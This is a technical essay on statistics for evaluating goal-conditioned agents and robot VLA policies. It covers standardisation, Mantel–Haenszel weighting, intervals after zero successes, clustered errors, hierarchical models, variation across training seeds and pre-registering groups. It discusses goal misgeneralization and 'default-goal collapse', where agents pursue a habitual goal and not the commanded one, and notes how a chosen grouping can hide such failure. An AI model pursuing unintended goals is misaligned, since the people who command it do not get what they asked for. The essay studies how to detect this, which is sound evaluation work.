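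Including the original tasks in training did not lower the success rate in every experiment. Another model trained on 16 new tasks from three suites succeeded on them in 6.2% of episodes, compared with 26.2% for π0.5 before retraining. Adding the 40 original tasks to the training raised the rate to 27.5%, or 22 of 80 episodes. Nine of the 16 new tasks came from Spatial, and the model succeeded in only three of the 45 episodes on those tasks (6.7%), compared with 19 of the 35 episodes on the others. Hou and Zhao again attribute the successes to new tasks that resemble original ones.

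### Stable averages and unstable goals

Gains and losses can also cancel within one agent as it trains. Åström and colleagues trained agents without external reward. Each agent chose a state of its environment as a goal, tried to reach it and learned from the attempt. The team tracked success on many goals throughout training.

In Frozen Lake, the average success rate over goals stabilised quickly, but success on individual goals fluctuated wildly in the agent that Åström and colleagues examined. Random slipping might explain some of this, but their second environment is deterministic. In it, an underpowered car has to build up speed by rolling between two hills, and each goal specifies a position and a velocity. The average rose slowly and steadily, while individual goals again went from success to failure and back. The researchers suspect that the agent forgot how to reach some goals as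 it learned others, or that training was unstable in some other way.

An average usually fluctuates less than its parts. If success rates on 25 goals fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 20 points each, their average has a standard deviation of four points. A flat average therefore doesn't show that an agent's success rates on individual goals have stopped changing. Two checkpoints (copies of an agent saved at different points in training) may have the same average but reach different goals. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its average could pick one that has just stopped reaching a goal users care about.

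This instability can't be called default-goal collapse, because Åström and colleagues do not report where the agent went when it missed a goal. Nor is the fluctuation inevitable. In their simplest environment, a grid with a cliff, the agents learned to reach all the reachable goals at nearly the same time. The average levelled off at about 80% because ten of the 48 goals were cliff squares, which send the agent back to the start.

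### Comparing agents on a common mix

If an evaluator has each agent's success rate in every group, a common mix can remove the effect of different test mixes. Choose weights w*_k that add up to 1, and compute for each agent:

S* = Σ w*_k s_k.

Statisticians call this direct standardisation. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces it to an 1840s dispute about the health of English districts. Edwin Chadwick had compared the average age at death in different places. F. G. P. Neison objected that a district with many young people will have many deaths at young ages, and recalculated each district's average as if its population had the same age distribution as London's.

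One possible common mix gives every group equal weight, but splitting held-out goals into near and far groups would then raise their combined weight from a half to two thirds. If one agent leads in every group, it wins under any common mix. Otherwise, the choice of weights can decide which agent wins, as it does for the two versions of π0.5.

Standardisation corrects only for the groups the evaluator has chosen. Keiding and Clayton describe a study by the economist Harald Westergaard of Danish doctors, 341 of whom died between 1815 and 1870. At the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, Westergaard would have expected 301 deaths, so the doctors looked unhealthy. But many of them lived in Copenhagen and other towns, where death rates were higher. Using separate rates for the capital, the provincial towns and the countryside, he expected 392 deaths, which made the doctors look healthy.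 He advised dividing the data further until the result stopped changing. Similarly, two agents may face the same share of held-out goals, but an evaluator who groups goals by frequency alone will miss it if one agent's held-out goals mostly lie where its default satisfies them.

Small groups cause another difficulty. Agent A's 10% on held-out goals rests on ten episodes, and an even mix gives that uncertain figure half of the weight. The Mantel–Haenszel method, from medical statistics, reduces this problem by averaging the differences between the agents with weights that depend on how many episodes both have in each group. With n_Ak and n_Bk for those numbers, the weight of group k is proportional to:

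n_Ak n_Bk / (n_Ak + n_Bk).

In the invented example, frequent goals get 79% of the weight and held-out goals get 21%, and agent B leads by 12.1 points. The method correctly reverses the pooled result and gives less weight to the held-out group, where A has few episodes.

Statisticians using the Mantel-Haenszel method traditionally assumed that the true difference was the same in every group. That assumption fails badly when an agent has collapsed, since the agent may lead on frequent goals and trail far behind on others. *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (2024) shows that in randomised trials the method can estimate the average effect without this assumption, if the differences do not vary too much. Evaluators still need to be careful with the margin of error, because a common formula for it assumes equal differences, as *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk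 differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) points out.

The Mantel–Haenszel method also cannot reveal collapse. When both agents run the same episodes, it weights each group in proportion to its size, so the result equals the difference between the agents' pooled scores. For the two versions of π0.5, it would give the same 0.9-point gap. The evaluator has to report the groups separately to show that one model leads on original tasks and the other on new ones.

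### Groups that depend on the agent's behaviour

Grouping can also mislead, in which case the pooled rate is the better guide. Suppose two agents receive the same 100 commands, and the evaluator groups the episodes by where each agent headed first.

| Where the agent headed first | Collapsed agent | Faithful agent |
|---|---|---|
| The commanded goal | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Somewhere else | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
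| All | 27 of 100 (27%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

The collapsed agent does better in both groups, yet the faithful agent carries out far more commands. The pooled comparison is fair here because both agents had the same commands, but the comparison within groups is not, because each agent's own choices determined which episodes fell into each group. If we standardised both agents to an even mix of the two groups, the collapsed agent would lead by 52.5% to 40%, because the adjustment would remove the effect of its main fault, that it seldom heads for the commanded goal.

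According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Judea Pearl proved that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subpopulation also makes it more likely overall, provided that the action does not change how the population divides into subpopulations. The choice of agent does not change which goals are on a fixed test, so grouping results by goal is safe. But it does change where the robot heads, what it touches and how long an episode lasts, so an evaluator can report those behaviours to explain a difference between agents but should not adjust for them when deciding which agent follows more commands.

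How often an agent trains on a goal can depend on the agent's own choices. If two agents learned from the same demonstrations, each goal's frequency is the same for both, and neither agent influenced it. But if each agent chose its own practice goals, their frequent goals may differ. One might have practised only easy goals and the other mostly hard ones, so comparing their success on frequent goals would favour the first. To look for collapse in a single agent, the evaluator should use that agent's own training record. To compare two agents, the evaluator should give both the same goals and group them by something neither agent influenced, such as the length of the shortest route.

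## How many episodes each group needs

Splitting a test into groups leaves fewer episodes in each group, so each group's success rate is less certain than the overall rate. Rare and held-out goals are the most useful for detecting default-goal collapse, but they often make up the smallest groups.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose an agent fails all n episodes in a group. If its true success rate is p and the episodes are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

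upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 0 successes in 20 episodes, the limit is 13.9%. It is 45% after five episodes, 26% after ten and 1.1% after 260.

The textbook margin of error fails here. It uses the standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate, and this is zero when p̂ is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *DynamicManip* (2026) uses for robot trials:

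(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

For 0 of 20, it runs from 0% to 16%. The upper end is above 13.9% because the interval is two-sided.

High scores from few episodes are also uncertain. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on a single new task and raised its success from 3.75% to 90%, but they measured the 90% on only ten episodes. The Wilson interval for nine successes in ten is 60% to 98%.

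Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't capture the uncertainty about a group with zero successes. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, reports 29 successes in 660 trials, with ten trials on each of 66 tasks, so at least 37 tasks had no successes. One of its bootstraps redraws each task's ten outcomes from the observed success rate, so a task with 0 of 10 gets 0 in every redraw and adds nothing to the margin of error. The paper warns that 0 of 10 does not mean the true rate is zero.

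### When 260 episodes come from 13 tasks

π0.5's 260 failures on Hou and Zhao's changed target locations came from 13 tasks with 20 episodes each. If the question is how often π0.5 succeeds on average on those 13 tasks, the 1.1% limit holds even if some tasks are harder than others. For any given average, 260 straight failures are most likely when all tasks have the same success rate, and the limit already assumes this.

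But an evaluator may want to know how π0.5 would do on other tasks with a changed location. Episodes of one task share the same objects and instruction, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose π0.5 always succeeded on a fifth of such tasks and always failed on the rest. The probability that a random sample of 13 tasks would include none it could do is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. This is just above 5%, so failing all 13 tasks does not rule out a true average success rate of 20% at the 95% level.

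Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which treats each group of related questions as a unit. With Y_ci for the score of episode i of task c, s̄ for the overall success rate and n for the total number of episodes, it is:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (Y_ci − s̄) )² ).

The clustered standard error formula adds up the deviations within each task before squaring them, so the error grows if all the episodes of a task score above average. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text.

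The three drawer tasks in LangGap show the effect on a robot. π0.5 succeeded in 13, 6 and 0 of 20 episodes, or 31.7% overall. The ordinary standard error is 6.0 points, which gives an interval of 20% to 43%. The clustered standard error is 15.3 points, which gives an interval of 2% to 62%. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because three tasks give little information about how much success rates vary between tasks. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals also contain the true rate too rarely in small samples.

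With 0 successes in 260 episodes, the clustered formula and resampling whole tasks both give a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues instead use a Bayesian model in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around an overall average. With their default assumptions, 0 successes in 20 episodes on each of 13 tasks gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 12% for that average. This limit depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how much tasks differ, since 13 identical results contain little information about those differences.

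To learn about new goals, an evaluator should add goals before adding repeats. If G goals have K episodes each, the variance of the average success rate is:

(V_between + V_within / K) / G,

where V_between is the variance of the true success rates across goals, and V_within is the average variance of single outcomes for a given goal. In an example of Miller's, true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. With 80 episodes, the standard error is 5.6 points for 80 goals tried once each, but 15.1 points for four goals tried 20 times each.

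### Telling 20% from a chance level of 10%

If ten equally common, mutually exclusive goals share a scene, a goal-blind agent scores at most 10%. Suppose another agent's true success rate is 20%. The table shows how many successes an evaluator would need to rule out 10% with a one-sided 5% test, and how often the 20% agent would get that many.

| Independent episodes | Successes needed | Chance that a 20% agent gets them |
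|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 37% |
| 40 | 8 | 56% |
| 78 | 13 | 81% |

With 20 episodes, the evaluator would usually fail to tell the agent from a goal-blind one. A conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference takes 78 episodes. If the evaluator has to estimate the 10% goal-blind success rate by running a goal-blind policy, the agent and that policy each need about 200 episodes for a two-sided test.

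If rare goals make up a tenth of the test, getting 78 episodes of them takes 780 in total. But a group's share of the episodes does not have to match its weight in the average. In the invented example with 70% frequent, 20% near and 10% far goals, the evaluator could run 78 episodes per group, 234 in all, and still weight the results 70/20/10. Compared with splitting the 234 episodes by weight, this would raise the standard error of the collapsed agent's pooled rate only from 1.9 to 2.1 points and give more than three times as many episodes with far goals.

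#### Robots and small budgets

Even 78 episodes is a lot to run on a real robot. Robot studies typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). An evaluator who tests for significance after every trial and stops at the first significant result will find too many false differences. The paper's method, STEP, avoids this by fixing the error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, then calculating when the evaluator may stop early.

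STEP separated two towel-folding policies with success rates of 56% and 92% after about 20 trials each. It could not separate two VLAs at 68% and 76% after 100 trials each. In a simulated block-stacking task, with a stricter error rate of 1%, it needed 225 trials each to separate 0% from 3%.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators can often tell policies apart sooner if they give partial credit for progress on a task. To detect default-goal collapse, evaluators should give credit only for steps that distinguish the commanded goal from the default. For example, a robot told to put the bowl on the stove may lift the bowl and then put it on the plate as usual. Lifting the bowl should earn no credit, because the robot does it for both goals.

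### Sharing information between goals

With many goals and few episodes of each, separate success rates are noisy, but one overall rate hides the differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates every goal's success rate from its own episodes and from the pattern across the other goals. A logistic model does this. With p_g for the agent's success rate on goal g:

log(p_g / (1 − p_g)) = β₀ + β₁F_g + β₂D_g + β₃F_gD_g + u_g.

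F_g is the logarithm of one plus the number of training episodes with the goal in that scene. Adding one avoids the logarithm of zero. D_g measures how similar the goal is to the default, for example by how much their outcomes overlap. The random effect u_g is the part of a goal's difficulty that frequency and similarity don't explain. These effects are assumed to follow a normal distribution with mean zero.

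The evaluator supplies one row per episode, with the goal, its frequency, its similarity and the outcome. The model returns the four coefficients, the spread of the random effects, and an estimated success rate with an interval for each goal. β₁ is the effect of frequency on success for goals that the default never satisfies. If the agent has collapsed to its default, β₁ should be large and positive, and β₃ should be negative because frequency matters less when the default satisfies the goal.

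A simpler formula from *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) shows how goals with little data borrow from the rest:

estimate = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ_g²) × (observed − μ).

Here μ is the average success rate across goals, τ is the spread of true success rates, and σ_g is the standard error for goal g. Suppose μ is 30% and τ is 20 points, and the agent fails every episode with one goal. If we compute σ_g from a 30% success rate, the estimate for that goal is about 15% after five episodes and 3% after 50.

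A statistical model that pulls each goal's estimated success rate towards the others reduces noise, but it can also make a real failure look milder. If the agent never reaches one goal, five episodes will not be enough to prevent this. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts beside the estimates.

Groups with no successes can also keep an ordinary logistic regression from settling on a value for a coefficient, because making the coefficient ever larger keeps improving the fit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) penalizes large coefficients to prevent this. Bayesian models use prior distributions for the same purpose, and *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for fitting them to AI evaluations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later found, on an agent benchmark,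 that estimates from Bayesian models changed less with the amount of data than those from resampling whole clusters.

These models still need enough goals. *WorkWorlds* (2026), an evaluation of office agents, had only eight tasks. Its designers did not use a random effect per task because they would have had to estimate its variance from those eight. Instead, they estimated the average difference across tasks and resampled whole tasks to get intervals, which they warn may not have exactly 95% coverage.

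#### When frequency and similarity go together

The model cannot separate the effects of frequency and similarity if the two nearly always rise and fall together. Suppose the test contains only frequent goals that the default satisfies and rare goals that it never satisfies, and the agent succeeds 95% of the time on the first kind and never on the second. The model fits equally well whether it attributes the gap to frequency, to similarity or to any mixture of the two. These explanations give different predictions for rare goals that the default satisfies, which the evaluator has not tested.

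A correlation r between two predictors increases the standard errors of their coefficients by a factor of about 1/√(1 − r²). This factor is 2.2 for the maze distances, whose correlation is 0.886, and would be 7.1 at a correlation of 0.99. The estimate of the interaction β₃ is especially unreliable because it depends on goals that are rare but similar to the default, or frequent but dissimilar.

A Bayesian model will still return an estimate in this situation, but it will come mostly from the prior. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about leaderboards where some combinations of model and software never occur. Before fitting the model, the evaluator should count the goals in each combination of frequency and similarity, and add goals where there are few or none.

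### Variation between training runs

An interval based on one trained agent's episodes applies only to that agent, because another agent trained in the same way may pursue a different goal.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They simplified a maze from Langosco and colleagues, whose agent had learned to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. In each main experiment, they trained 100 agents with the same procedure and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's initial values and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes, each with two objects.

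Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. Both groups reached their objects efficiently, so the random seed had changed the agents' goal without reducing their skill.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to how the agents process colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either. Agents that relied on green would tend to choose a green line in the test, while those that relied on red would tend to choose the gem. In a second set of 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

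They also measured accidental success. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer would need about 1,500 training runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 512 runs. Even a common failure may not appear in a few runs. If five runs show no collapse, the upper limit on the share of runs that collapse is still 45%, at 95% confidence.

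These small agents received no commands, so the results do not tell us how much VLAs vary between runs. But more test episodes cannot reduce this kind of uncertainty. If R training runs each face the same G goals with K episodes per goal, and run and goal effects simply add up, the variance of the average success rate is:

V_run / R + V_between / G + V_within / (R G K).

Increasing K shrinks only the last term. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit when they ranked language models that run inside different agent software. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the test included too few kinds of agent software.

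The number of runs also limits how precisely an evaluator can estimate V_run. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives each trained agent its own random effect, with ten agents per condition, and warns that ten can give only an imprecise estimate of the variance between them. Few laboratories can afford to train a large VLA even ten times, so a report on one model should make claims about that model, not about the method that produced it.

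### Choosing groups after seeing the results

A sceptic may object that a critic who tries enough groupings can make any agent look as if it has collapsed. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every goal, and the evaluator runs five episodes on each of 40 goals. The agent has a 91% chance of failing three or more of the five episodes on at least one goal. The critic could group such goals after the test, invent a reason why they belong together and report a success rate of 40% or less.

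The evaluator can guard against this by fixing the groups, similarity measure, bin edges and number of episodes before the test. The evaluator should also fix the suspected default goals in advance, if necessary by running separate pilot episodes to find them. If an unexpected group stands out later, the evaluator can run new episodes to check whether the failure is real.

Testing many planned groups also produces false alarms. When comparing several robot policies, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 groups and an overall error rate of 5%, each group's test would use a threshold of 0.25%.

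The objection is much stronger against moderate gaps than against total failure. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would fail 20 independent episodes in a row about once in 10¹⁴ attempts, so no plausible amount of searching would produce such a result by chance. The evaluator must still check that a capable agent could reach the goals in those episodes.

Developers can also choose groups that hide a failure. Readers can try other groupings if the evaluator publishes each episode's goal, starting state, training run and outcome, along with the task the agent carried out. With these records, they can compute clustered standard errors and compare agents on the same goals, which usually gives a smaller margin of error than comparing two averages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, works from a table of individual results for this reason.

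### A reporting table

The table below gives results for the collapsed agent from the 70/20/10 example, with 100 episodes per group. The ten frequent goals are equally common and mutually exclusive. Each held-out episode has a different goal. When the agent receives a held-out goal, it pursues the most similar frequent one. All numbers are invented, and the group intervals are Wilson intervals.

| Test goals | Weight | Goals | Episodes | Success | 95% interval | Goal-blind baseline | Accidental success |
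|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 70% | 10 | 100 | 95% | 89–98% | 10% | 0% |
| Held-out, near | 20% | 100 | 100 | 60% | 50–69% | 6% | 62% |
| Held-out, far | 10% | 100 | 100 | 2% | 1–7% | 0% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 210 | 300 | 78.7% | 75–82% | 8% | 13% |

The evaluator measures accidental success while the agent pursues a different frequent goal, which for held-out goals is the most similar one.

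The goal-blind agent picks one of the ten frequent goals regardless of the command. It seldom picks the one closest to a near goal, so it scores only 6% on that group. The collapsed agent scores 60%, so it must be using its goal input. But it would pass 62% of these episodes by pursuing the frequent goal most similar to the commanded one, so its score is not evidence that it pursued the held-out goals themselves.

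Even ten episodes on far goals would almost always be enough to tell the collapsed agent from the faithful one. With a success rate of 80%, the faithful agent would reach at least five of the ten goals more than 99% of the time, while the collapsed agent would almost never reach five.
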